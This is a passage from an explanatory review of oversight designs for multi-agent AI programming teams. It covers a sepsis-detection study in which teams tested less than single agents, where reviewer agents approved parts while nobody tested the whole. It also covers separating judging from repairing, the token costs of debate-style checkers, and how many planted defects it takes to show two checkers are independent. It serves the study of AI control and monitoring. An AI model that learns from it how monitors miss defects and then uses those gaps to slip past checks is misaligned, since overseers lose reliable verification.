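The researchers then changed the team in several ways and calculated how much of each improvement the extra testing, noticing and fixing could explain. The table covers 1,054 runs across the five models and shows gains over the basic team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught.

| Arrangement | Gain over the basic team | Gain left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing | Share explained |
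|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 3.2 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

The safety lead, one of the eight programmer agents, was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any agent's files. The manager wrote the safety document, which stated the safety requirements, before dividing up the work. The document didn't lead to more testing, but the researchers think it made the agents more cautious in their own parts. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable arrangement.

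Adding reviewers didn't reliably help. The researchers tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements consistently brought teams back to the level of a single agent, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety. Any design that relies on more reviewers may have the same problem, because each reviewer may approve a part while nobody tests the whole.

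The explanation fits the sepsis task better than the study's other programming task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation. Teams also did worse on the recommender, by 12 to 17 points for four of the models and 3 points for Mythos Preview. But testing, noticing and fixing explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage there, and that share wasn't statistically significant. The researchers observed these behaviours in both tasks but didn't control them, so a careful run might have done well for other reasons. The study also used only Claude models, and it measured how agents balance two stated goals, which differs from finding a hidden defect.

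Still, the safety lead both judged changes and applied them, which raises a problem for designs like PROCTOR, where no component may do both. Dividing these powers keeps a component from approving its own mistakes, but it can leave nobody responsible for the whole result. One possible compromise is to make one component responsible for testing the whole system and let it block a release, while another makes the repairs and a fixed test confirms them. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test that arrangement.

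### What the extra roles cost

The costs in the first table are measured in different ways, so they are most useful for comparisons within a case. One-round D3 used 3.6 times as many tokens as a single judge, and multi-round D3 used 5.5 times as many. In the tests by Elasky and colleagues, rebuttals nearly doubled the cost of judging a program without improving accuracy. RvB used fewer tokens than its baseline.

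Demonstrations appear to use many more tokens than arguments. RvB used about 511,000 tokens per vulnerability and PROCTOR about 450,000 per test case, compared with 31,000 for an answer and a critique on a programming problem. However, the agents used those tokens to work through the whole task. Rerunning a finished test uses almost none, so the average per version checked falls each time the same test is used on a later version.

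Debate training adds costs only while the model is learning, because users receive the proposer's answer without a critic or a judge.

None of these figures includes the expert time needed to measure how good the checkers are. Jain and colleagues estimate that experts spent 200 hours labelling the comments from five models. Of those comments, 330 were invalid, or one for about every 36 minutes of expert time. At that rate, collecting 100 known defects would take about 60 hours.

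Even 100 defects might not be enough to show whether two checkers are independent. With the miss rates in the invented example, both checkers would miss about 12 of the 100 if their misses were independent and about 23 if the correlation were 0.5. By chance, the count could range from about 7 to 20 in the first case and from 16 to 32 in the second, so a result of 18 would fit either. A developer can get known defects more easily by planting them, as DARPA did, or by collecting past incidents, as Anthropic does, though planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones.
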